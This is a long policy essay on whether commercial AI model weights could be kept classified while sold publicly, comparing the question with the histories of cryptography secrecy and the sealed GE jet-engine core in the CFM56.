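# Can AI models be kept classified and still be sold to the public?

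## What classifying a commercial AI model would mean

When a government classifies information, it marks it as secret by law, so that only people it has vetted, and who need the information for their work, may have it. Governments have long classified weapons designs, codes and intelligence reports. Whether they should also classify the most capable artificial intelligence models is a newer question, and a difficult one, because private companies build these models and make their money by running them for hundreds of millions of people. Some older technologies, including jet engines and satellite navigation, were both secret and commercial. Whether an AI model can be both depends first on what a model consists of and what secrecy law requires of everyone who handles it.

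### A model and its copies

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. During training, a company runs enormous amounts of text through the model on thousands of specialized chips and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Further training turns it into a useful assistant. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it costs far less than training. RAND (2024), the American policy research organization, cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and estimated inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are old now, but they show why a thief would want the weights, since stealing them avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, the thief would then need only chips for inference and the model's architecture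 (the arrangement of its parts), which might be possible to work out from the weights.

Serving a model to the public requires many copies of its weights. Chips can compute only with weights stored in their own memory, and one set of chips can handle only so many users at a time. A company with many users therefore loads the same weights onto many sets of chips in many buildings, which a cloud provider often owns. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that large and heavily used models are the most likely to run in commercial data centers.

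Customers who use a model through an application programming interface, or API, send requests and get answers back, but never receive the file containing the model's weights. Some companies publish their weights, and anyone can then run the model on their own machines, where, as NTIA noted, it is harder to monitor what people do with it. Classifying a file that is already on the internet would have no useful effect, so the question matters only for models that companies keep behind an API.

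### What the US rules require

The American classification system is based on Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in 2009. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, wrote in August 2026 that the order still defines the rules, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. A separate statute also covers nuclear weapons design.

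Under the order, an authorized official may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. Ordinary damage makes it Confidential, serious damage Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" Top Secret. The information must also fall into one of several categories, including cryptology, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, so a powerful AI model would easily qualify. The government must also own the information, control it, or have had it produced, which is a harder condition to meet. A model that a company trained with its own money does not clearly meet it unless the government first gains control of the model by contract or statute.

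Officials are not allowed to classify something to restrain competition. They must also set a date or event for declassifying whatever they classify, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five, with exceptions for things like the identities of spies.

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. Even a Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't give someone access to everything classified at that level. Clearances are also slow. ClearanceJobs, a site for cleared workers, reported that Top Secret cases at the Defense Department's vetting agency were taking 243 days on average in 2026, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives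 a lower figure for the investigation, about 60 days, but leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) requires companies that hold classified material to keep it in approved containers or closed areas, and to process it only on computer systems that a government official has authorized. Anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarizes classified information must also carry its markings over to the new document, which is called derivative classification. If government experts put Secret questions to a chatbot, the log that repeats those questions is Secret too.

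### Trade secrets and export controls

AI companies already protect their weights as trade secrets. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner decides who sees it. Courts will punish someone who steals the information, but not a rival who develops it independently.

An export control is a legal limit on giving technology to foreigners. The government sets the limit by nationality and destination. An American engineer may work on a controlled item without a security clearance, but showing the technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. The company may still sell the item at home, and abroad if it has any license it needs. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists export controls among the tools a government could use on model weights, along with three others: bans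 on distributing them widely, licenses for firms that receive them, and limits on who may use an API. Export controls have to apply before the weights get out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

Nobody, citizen or foreigner, may handle a classified item until the government has cleared them and their job requires it. Under export controls, by contrast, most Americans may handle an item unless a rule prohibits it.

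### The parts one could classify

"Classifying a model" could mean that a government classifies at least one of five things: the model's weights, training methods, training data, test results, or outputs.

The weights are in some ways the easiest to guard, which is partly why RAND concentrated on them. They run to terabytes, so stealing them is easier to notice than stealing a memo. Most employees who use the weights never need to read the whole file, so a company can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

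Training methods are much harder to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These exist in code, in documents, on screens and in people's heads. Experts at a workshop held for the paper thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can apply a stolen method to one generation of models after another, but needs chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights work at once.

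Much training data comes from the public web or commercial brokers, and a government cannot make it secret afterward. Data that was classified to begin with is the exception. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to train copies of commercial models on military secrets, inside accredited data centers and with cleared staff. Until then, the models could be used to read classified documents but could not be trained on them. A model trained on surveillance reports may be able to repeat parts of them, so officials would very likely have to treat that copy's weights as classified. The original model, which was not trained on the secrets, could stay on sale.

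Test results are already partly secret. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate." The same section cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing. A company could therefore sell a model to anyone while part of the government's assessment of it remains classified.

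A model's outputs can also be sensitive. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Keeping the weights secret would not contain sensitive discoveries like these if the public could still query the model.

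A government can classify one of these parts and leave the rest unclassified, and the United States has done so. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an ordinary commercial product, would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no frontier model (one about as capable as the best of its time) had previously run in a top secret environment.

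After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, written at a classification level that NNSA staff could share. The company used the list to build a filter. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some people who were discussing news from the Middle East. The NNSA kept the other information it needed to protect classified, the weights remained a trade secret, and Claude stayed on sale throughout.

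### Why the weights are the hard case

That arrangement worked because the secret part never had to leave the secure setting. A commercial model's weights, however, have to be on the machines that process customers' requests. Classification restricts access, but a commercial service needs many machines, staff, suppliers and users, and nearly every one of these conflicts with a specific rule.

A data center technician who replaces broken parts could have "access" to classified weights without ever looking at them, because the rules for contractors define access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information." Technical measures that keep the weights unreadable might change that, but someone would have to persuade the government that they work. A cloud provider that stored the weights as a subcontractor would need a company clearance as well as clearances for its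 employees. Contractors must also make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that require access, and the rare exceptions never extend to Top Secret material. These limits would hurt an industry that recruits researchers from all over the world. If a foreign investor has the power to steer the company's decisions, the company cannot get a clearance until it has satisfied the government that the investor will not get access to classified information. Physically separating the unit that does the classified work is one accepted remedy.

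A public API also has to be connected to the internet, which is a problem for a classified model. In March 2026 ISOO (2026) reminded federal agencies that their staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that is internet-enabled, or that connects to any environment not accredited for such material. The notice is about what officials type into a chatbot and does not deal with secret weights, but it would be strange to allow a Secret model on an internet-facing machine where a Secret paragraph is forbidden.

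RAND met the same obstacle in 2024, when its researchers were studying theft. They assumed that frontier models must be highly available online, typically through an inference API, and acknowledged that this creates "challenging constraints" on how far anyone can isolate them, at least in commercial use. The simplest protection is an air gap, which means that a system has no network connection to the outside world. A company can air-gap a model it uses only in-house, but not the copies that answer the public. This is why a company with customers finds it so hard to reach the higher levels of RAND's security scale for model weights.

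Users are the least clear case. A customer who asks for a recipe learns nothing about the weights that anyone would want to classify, so the public could arguably use a classified model without having access to classified information. But a rival that collects enough answers can copy some of the model's abilities without having its weights. It does this through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

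A single yes or no for "the model" as a whole would not be very useful. Keeping a secret from a customer is different from keeping it from a rival company, and a foreign intelligence service is harder to keep out than either. Secrets also stay useful for very different lengths of time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some training methods give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years, and that outsiders can infer some of them by watching how a model behaves. The normal ten-year limit on classification is very long by comparison. Evidence can settle which parts of a commercial model can stay secret, from whom, and for how long. An answer has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as a prediction that no foreign laboratory will have a given training method within a year of its first use.

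## Cryptography moves from government secret to ordinary product, 1969 to 2000

Cryptography is the science of secret writing. A cipher scrambles a message using an algorithm, which is the procedure, and a key, which is a secret number that lets the right person unscramble it. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on ciphers and kept it classified. By 2000, American companies could sell strong ciphers almost anywhere in the world. Among the older technologies, cryptography is probably the closest to AI, because a cipher, like a file of weights, is only information and costs almost nothing to copy.

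### One discovery, made twice

In the 1960s, armies had to deliver secret keys to everyone who needed to communicate, and so many keys had become hard to manage. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report about a secure phone line. The listener added noise to the line, which drowned out the speaker for any eavesdropper, and then subtracted the noise at his end. The speaker needed no key because the listener took part in the encryption.

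Lying in bed one night, Ellis wondered whether an ordinary cipher could work that way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could in principle. He circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970. His number theory was weak, by his own account, so he left the practical methods to colleagues.

Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them and sends out the product, N. To encrypt a message, the sender treats it as a number, raises it to the power N, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can encrypt a message this way, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and finding them from a large N is extremely hard.

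Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Both start from a public base x and a public modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of x^a after division by q, and the other does the same with a secret b. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and takes the remainder again, which gives both the same key, the remainder of x^(ab). If x is 3, q is 17 and the secrets are 6 and 7, they send each other 15 and 11, and both end up with 8. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to work out the secrets.

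GCHQ told nobody outside the agency. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, proposed the family of methods now called public-key cryptography. That November they published the same key exchange that Williamson had found. He had thought of it much earlier but had written it up internally only three months before. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA, which is named after their initials. Cocks's version is a special case of it. The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, though it accepted that the two men had used no classified material. By then the technique was already in print.

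GCHQ was therefore alone in having the basic idea for about six years and a working method for a little over three. It did not disclose its work until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that the British had discovered the idea independently. He also recalled Ellis telling him that the outsiders had done much more with it than GCHQ had. Ellis also acknowledged that nobody in the closed community had anticipated a scheme that Hellman and Ralph Merkle built on a puzzle called the knapsack problem, although the scheme turned out to be weak.

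### A published cipher and two secrecy orders

In January 1977 the National Bureau of Standards published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for businesses and for unclassified government data. Its design was public. IBM had developed the cipher with the NSA's involvement, and critics suspected the agency of weakening it. Senate investigators concluded in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with part of the design, but had not tampered with the algorithm. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts these findings.

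The key was 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. Each additional bit doubles the work of trying them all. A government could therefore publish a cipher's design and still control its strength through the key length, and American export policy relied on this for years.

Officials could also silence private inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if the agency's head believes disclosure would harm national security. Unlike the classification order described in the previous section, the Act doesn't require the government to own or control the invention. But it takes effect only when someone applies for a patent.

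George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device in April 1978. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he violated it. Davida first heard of the order over the phone, while several students waiting in his office overheard the call. His department might already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had included some of the material in a grant proposal. The Patent Office lifted the order in June, after newspapers across the country had reported on it. NSA director Bobby Inman later called it a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. Inman said the question of a secrecy order would not have arisen if Davida had published in a journal.

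At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors, who had built a voice scrambler for phones and radios. According to Time, the device cost about $100, far less than competing devices, and the inventors had turned down research contracts and consulting work from the agency. Two of the NSA's own directorates opposed classifying it. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history that records one official's view that so much similar technology was already public that it was "too late to try to close the door." Inman imposed the order anyway, on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favor of national security. The Patent Office rescinded it in October 1978. Inman complained that the controversy had helped sell the device, since buyers could infer that anything the NSA wanted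 to suppress must be good.

These cases were unusual. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried classification markings, mostly from the government or its contractors. The law worked smoothly on people who already worked under secrecy rules, but Davida and Nicolai had never agreed to keep secrets and could talk to newspapers.

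### Clipper: a secret cipher in a product for sale

A government can also let people buy a product while hiding how it works. The same House committee described a copper-based ship paint that the Navy developed during the Second World War. In 1950 the Navy's patent lawyer testified that he could give anyone a barrel and defy them to analyze and reproduce the paint within a reasonable time, whereas a patent application would have revealed the whole formula. But some radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft were themselves Confidential, apparently because a laboratory could have learned from them how they affected radar. By 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. Melting it would have left metal on the furnace walls, making the furnace Confidential too. The Air Force, facing a disposal bill of around $650,000, declassified the tiles.

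In 1993 the NSA tried to do with a cipher what the Navy had done with paint. AT&T had announced a device in 1992 that encrypted ordinary phone calls with DES, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, promising to buy a significant number of the phones at over $1,000 each. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) is an account by Matt Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time.

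The alternative was the Clipper chip, which ran a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack's 80-bit key had over 16 million times as many possible values as the DES key. The company Mykotronx made the chips under government license, using tamper-resistant hardware meant to stop anyone from opening a chip and working out the algorithm. Manufacturers could freely export products containing the chips, which they could not do with products that used other strong encryption.

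In return, the government kept the ability to decrypt conversations. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, and two agencies each held one half of a copy of that key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Before a conversation began, the chip sent a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data so that the receiving chip could detect a false package. The chip encrypted the whole package with another key that all Clipper devices shared.

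Police with wiretap authority would record the call and open the package to find the chip's serial number. The two agencies would then each supply their half of that chip's permanent key, and the combined key would decrypt the key for the conversation. To stop users from leaving out the package, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

Blaze wanted to know how well that refusal worked. NSA staff had visited Bell Labs to answer questions, and later invited him to their headquarters, gave him sample computer cards containing a related chip, and agreed that he could publish his findings. He could not see inside the chip, so he altered the package and watched which versions the chip accepted. The receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has just 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying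 fake packages until the other chip accepted one. The two sides could then hold a conversation encrypted with the NSA's strong cipher that the police could not unlock. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page in 1994.

The flaw mattered because the system existed to provide wiretap access. The flaw was unrelated to the strength of the Skipjack cipher. Secrecy had protected the cipher's design, but Blaze, an outsider, found the flaw by experimenting with the finished product, without knowing how the cipher worked.

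Blaze thought that Clipper would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys was an attractive target for thieves, and criminals had little reason to buy a phone that the police could unlock. Clipper also required a special chip, while ordinary software could increasingly do encryption almost for free. Only AT&T ever produced a full product with the chip.

In June 1998 the NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher and a related key-exchange algorithm. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) presents this as help for industry, which could now build cheaper products in software and on smartcards that would work with the department's own equipment. In Crypto-Gram's *Declassifying Skipjack*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that he thought the NSA was covering for a mistake, since the Pentagon had built its messaging system around classified algorithms, which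 tied the system to tamper-resistant cards. On either account, secrecy had made the cipher too cumbersome for its own users.

### Export limits give way

For most of this period, Americans could make, sell and use encryption freely domestically, but they needed a State Department license to export it, under the same rules that covered weapons. The rules also applied to free software on the internet, since foreigners could download it. Software companies sell the same products worldwide, so the export limits also discouraged them from putting strong encryption into the products they sold in the United States.

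The rules also restricted what people could publish. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the rules violated the First Amendment where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. The department never published this opinion, and Inman disagreed with it. Daniel Bernstein took the question to court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish a cipher he had developed as a doctoral student at Berkeley.

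Bernstein won in the trial court and again in the Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The appeals court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, could be protected speech, and that officials had far too much discretion over who could publish it. Under the export rules by then, anyone could export a printed book of encryption code but needed a license to export the same code on a disk.

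The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that ruling. In April 2000 it sent the case back to the lower court because the government had changed the rules. Bernstein objected that the new rules were still too strict, but he lost in 2003 for lack of standing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

The government had been loosening its export limits in stages. In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Early exceptions favored banks and products with a key recovery feature, a successor to escrow. In 1998 officials relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and in September 1999 they announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export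 Controls*. Rules issued in January 2000 went further, letting American companies sell any encryption product to private customers abroad without a license, and widely available retail products even to foreign governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). In most cases the companies needed only a one-time review.

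One reason was foreign availability, meaning how easily customers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Computerwoche noted that strong Finnish encryption software was on sale while American firms were still restricted, and that Sun Microsystems announced in 1997 that it would sell a 128-bit security product written by a company in Moscow. By then the American limit was shutting American programmers out of a market without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Even the NSA came to support looser controls in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

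The government then adopted public ciphers for its own secrets. In 2001 it replaced DES with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the winner of an open international competition. In June 2003 it approved AES for classified information, with 128-bit keys for material up to Secret and longer keys for Top Secret, though the NSA still had to certify the equipment. Publishing a cipher does not guarantee that it is sound, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. But anyone can now read the algorithm that protects Top Secret documents, and knowing it does not let them decrypt those documents without the key.

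### What carries over to model weights

The GCHQ secret was vulnerable because rediscovering it took so little. Ellis needed only a few minutes and an old report to come up with the idea. Nobody could work out a frontier model's weights by thought alone, so in this respect weights are far easier to keep secret than public-key cryptography was.

However, a rival needs only a model about as good, not the same weights. To build one, it needs the training methods, which other researchers can discover independently. When GCHQ held its lead, few people outside governments were looking for what Ellis had found. Many researchers at competing companies are now working on the same problems in AI, so it would be surprising if a training method stayed secret for six years, and even three would be a long time. Better methods also lower the cost of matching any given model, so that cost protects its weights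 less as they age.

The other reason cryptography could go public was that its security did not depend on hiding the design. If the algorithm is good, only the key has to stay secret. A key is short, different users have different ones, and anyone who suspects a theft can switch to a new one almost at once. A model has no equivalent. Its weights are both the product and the secret, every machine that serves the public has the same copy, and training a replacement after a theft does not disable the stolen copy. The people who used Skipjack lost nothing when the NSA published it, but a company whose weights get out has lost control of the model. The safety of open ciphers is therefore a poor argument that open weights would be equally safe.

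Some cryptographic inventions did stay secret for decades, but they were never sold to customers. In 1980 the NSA still had secrecy orders on six inventions from the 1930s, four of them by the government cryptologist William Friedman. Two more of Friedman's inventions were so secret that nobody had filed patent applications for them. He was not allowed to sell his secret inventions commercially or to foreign governments, and in 1956 Congress paid him $100,000 in compensation.

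The Clipper chip is the closest of these cases to a commercial AI model. Its algorithm, Skipjack, stayed classified for five years inside hardware that the public could buy. That is encouraging for engineers who hope to seal model weights inside special processors (confidential computing), but it was a weak test because hardly anyone bought the phones that used the chip. AI companies have far more customers, although those customers never get physical access to the hardware.

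The law might favor secrecy more for weights than it did for ciphers. The judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and contrasted it with compiled code, which only a computer can use. Weights are much closer to compiled code because people don't read them. A company could still argue that its researchers have a right to publish their methods, but it would have a harder time arguing that the weights themselves are speech.

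## A bomber's engine core is sold sealed in airliners, from 1971

Copying a jet engine takes a factory and years of practice, whereas anyone can copy a cipher for almost nothing. The US government relied on that difference in the 1970s, when it let General Electric (GE) use the core, or central part, of a bomber engine in an airliner engine. GE was developing the bomber engine, the F101, for the Air Force's B-1, and it made the airliner engine jointly with a French company. The government tried to keep the French from learning how GE made the core. The airliner engine, the CFM56, became the most widely used of its kind in the world.

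### What the core does

An airliner's engine has a large fan at the front. In the first CFM56, about six times as much air flowed around the core as through it, and that outer stream produced most of the thrust. CFM International's *Success Built On Commitment* defines the core as the compressor, the combustor and the high-pressure turbine. The compressor squeezes the air with rows of spinning blades, and the combustor burns fuel in it. The hot gas drives the high-pressure turbine, which turns the compressor through a shaft. The gas then leaves the core and drives a second turbine, which turns the fan.

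The hotter a core runs, the more power it can produce for its weight. The gas can be hotter than the melting point of the metal in the turbine, so manufacturers cast the blades from special alloys, with internal channels that carry cooler air from the compressor. Each blade also has to survive enormous forces as it spins.

For a long time engineers could not design such parts by calculation alone. According to *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France* (Lasserre, 2005), a history by French engineers and officials, each manufacturer improved on its previous engines in small steps and relied heavily on experience. A rival with a finished blade can measure its shape and analyze its alloy, but can't tell from the blade how the maker cast it or which earlier versions cracked.

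### A refusal, then a summit

Snecma, France's state-owned engine maker (now part of Safran), needed a partner to enter the airliner business. Its executives proposed a joint engine to GE in Boston in April 1970, according to GE's own history, *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019). The two companies signed a collaboration agreement in November 1971. They planned an engine with about 20,000 pounds of thrust, which the industry called the ten-ton engine, and GE would contribute the F101 core.

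Sending the core to France required an export license, and in September 1972 the White House refused one. Treasury secretary George Shultz argued that the deal would give a foreign government critical technology, developed with American money, years before the bomber entered service. The government also objected that building the engine with the French would limit American jobs, The Cincinnati Enquirer reported in *GE Gets OK To Build Jet Engines With French* (1973). The Defense Department also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, according to a company-sponsored FlightGlobal history.

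GE offered a compromise in early 1973. It would export the core in late 1974 instead of 1973, take charge of assembling the engines, and do the most sensitive testing in the United States. Peter Flanigan told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)* that this reduced many of the security risks but did not eliminate them. Even the later date was three years earlier than Defense Department practice usually allowed.

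Flanigan's case for approval was mostly economic. The new engine would cost about $350 million to develop, and neither GE nor its American rival Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay for one alone. Both thought they needed foreign partners to keep access to foreign markets. If Washington refused, the Europeans might form an engine consortium without any American company. Flanigan acknowledged that the deal would make Snecma a stronger competitor in the long run. The Defense Department wanted to refuse the license and keep pressing for an all-American engine.

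The officials also argued over money. The government had spent about $100 million on the parts of the core that the new engine would use. Under GE's existing contract, the government could recover $45–50 million of that from foreign commercial sales. GE offered a royalty of $20,000 per engine, which by GE's own forecasts would bring in about $80 million. The Defense Department wanted $100 million, half of it before any sales, but GE already had a valid contract, so the government could not force it to pay more.

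Nixon met the French president, Georges Pompidou, at Reykjavik on May 31 and June 1, 1973. Pompidou had made the engine a personal cause, but Nixon "couldn't have cared less about this," according to a White House science consultant whom Kennedy quotes. Nixon approved the license on two conditions. France had to sign an agreement on physical security and the protection of the technology, and assure the United States that it would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. Shultz, who had defended the refusal, now supported approval.

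The United States was also willing to help France, an ally, with far more dangerous things. At the same summit, Nixon offered Pompidou assistance with France's nuclear program without political conditions, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. The government needed one set of safeguards to keep France from gaining a commercial advantage and the Soviet Union from gaining a military one.

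### The locked room

A GE spokesman told reporters that the technology would be "shared and still protected." GE made the cores in the United States and shipped them to Snecma's plant in France, where they went into a locked room that even Snecma's president could not enter. Snecma brought the front and rear sections of the engine into the room, GE employees attached them to the core, and the assembled engine left the room for finishing.

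The arrangement was possible because the partners could divide the engine cleanly. Snecma made the fan and the low-pressure parts. It needed to know how these would connect to the core, but not how to cast a turbine blade. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, a 1976 paper on how the companies managed the work, treats defining and controlling these interfaces as a separate task, alongside security. By then four engines were on test, two in each country.

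Such strict secrecy can only have worked in the early years, because once an airline owns an engine, its mechanics or a repair shop must be able to take the core apart. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, published a statement from CFM that close to 40 shops compete to overhaul CFM56 engines and that CFM itself does only about a third of the work. The core remained protected because its parts were hard to make.

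CFM International, the joint company that GE and Snecma founded in 1974, went its first five years without an airline order. In April 1979 the partners were about two weeks from freezing development when United Airlines chose the engine for its older DC-8s. Delta and the cargo airline Flying Tigers soon did the same. The US Air Force picked it for its tanker aircraft in January 1980, and Boeing and Airbus then offered it on the 737 and the A320.

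GE's royalty offer had implied sales of about 4,000 engines. By 1999 CFM had orders for more than 13,000, worth about $65 billion, according to GE Aerospace's *CFM Marks 25th Anniversary, Delivers 10,000th Engine At 1999 Paris Air Show* (1999). By June 2018 the partners had built 32,645. Shultz's objection about timing was correct. The Carter administration canceled the first version of the B-1 in 1977, and its successor entered service in 1986, four years after airliners began flying with the bomber's core.

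### How much the French learned

In the mid-1980s, more than ten years into the partnership, Snecma could not build cores as good as American ones. The National Academies' *Competitive Assessment of Technology* found that Snecma's work on its share of the CFM56 was as good as American manufacturers' work. But the company lacked a complete technology base, particularly in advanced compressors, combustors and high-temperature turbines, the three parts of a core. Its planned fighter engine, the M88, was about eight to ten years behind the latest American ones.

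This is good evidence that Snecma had not simply absorbed GE's methods, but it would be stronger if anyone knew how fast Snecma would have progressed without the CFM56. By the mid-1990s the company had built an experimental core of its own, and its chief executive, Bernard Dufour, wanted part, but not all, of the core in CFM's next engine. He told Julian Moxon of Flight International that he was impatient "after working 25 years with the same CFM core."

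Lasserre attributes Snecma's success in airliner engines mainly to what it learned from French military engines. He was a French government engine official, and most of his contributors came from the industry, so they had reason to credit French work. Still, military programs let Snecma practice making whole engines, which assembling someone else's core did not. Working alongside GE's engineers for twenty years probably also helped, if only by teaching Snecma what airlines expect of an engine.

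There is less evidence about the Soviet Union. None of these histories describes a Soviet copy of the core, but company histories would be unlikely to mention one, and a successful theft might have stayed secret.

China is a different test because it has bought Western engines openly. The state planemaker Comac chose CFM's newer engine, the LEAP, for its C919 airliner in 2009, and the aircraft entered service in 2023. When the US Commerce Department stopped LEAP sales to Comac in 2025, China's own engine for the aircraft was still years from completion, according to Flying. ch-aviation's *US to lift restrictions on engine exports to COMAC* described the ban as retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earth exports, and Washington lifted it after several weeks. Access to the LEAP had not enabled China to make its own engine, so the United States could still use the supply as leverage.

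House investigators concluded in the Cox Report, which is on GovInfo, that China had obtained American jet engine technology by diverting engines from civilian uses, by buying them, and through joint ventures. Their main example was a family of Garrett engines, not the CFM56. Until 1991, exporters needed an individual license to sell Garrett engines to China, with conditions meant to stop China from using them to improve its military engines. The Commerce Department then removed the controls, which ended the government's review of each sale.

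A 1991 appendix to another National Academies study, separate from the panel's own findings, said that the critical technology of airliner engines is in the design, materials and manufacturing processes, "not in the end products." If that is right, a government can let the engines be sold almost anywhere as long as it protects the knowledge of how to make them.

### A sealed core and a file on a rented server

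A company that runs its AI model on rented servers is in roughly GE's position, and the cloud provider is in Snecma's. The provider owns the building and supplies much of the equipment, but it isn't entitled to examine the secret model it houses. Like GE, the AI company wants to sell what its technology does without revealing how it works.

Physical custody was fairly easy for GE. In the early years there were only a few cores, and GE knew where each one was. A complete CFM56 weighs over two tons, so its owner would notice if it disappeared. Model weights sit on machines in many buildings, and an intruder can copy them over a network while leaving the originals in place. A locked room would still help against a curious technician, and some engineers hope to build an equivalent into the chips. Unlike the locked room in France, though, these protections would have to work while the model is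 answering requests from the public.

Hosted weights are in one respect sealed better than the engine core was, because airlines received the core itself and could open it, while an API customer gets only answers. The company can also cut that customer off at once, whereas an airline that loses its supplier can keep flying the engines it has. But a model's answers are a weakness, because a rival can train its own model on them, a method called distillation. By comparison, measuring a CFM56's thrust and fuel use gives a rival a target but very little help in building a turbine.

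The analogy is weakest after a theft. Someone who stole a CFM56 core would have one core, and would need years to learn how to manufacture more, if they ever could. The need for reverse engineering therefore protected GE even after airlines had taken delivery. Stolen weights need no reverse engineering and work immediately on as many chips as the thief has, so finished weights are worth guarding as closely as the means of producing them.

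Training methods are more like GE's manufacturing knowledge. The weights don't contain a record of the data the company rejected or the experiments that failed, so a thief who copies them gets one model but may not be able to train its successor.

Such know-how probably protects an AI company for a much shorter time than it protected GE. Building a new turbine takes foundries, test stands and people who have made turbines before, but a competitor with enough chips may be able to try a leaked training method the same week.

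On the other hand, a model's secrets may not need to be kept as long as the engine core's. GE and Snecma were still selling engines with the same basic core after 25 years, so a leak in the first decade could have hurt them for many years. A model loses much of its value when a better one appears. The core's export was delayed by about a year, which made little difference over the life of the engine, but a delay that long could last for most of a model's useful life.

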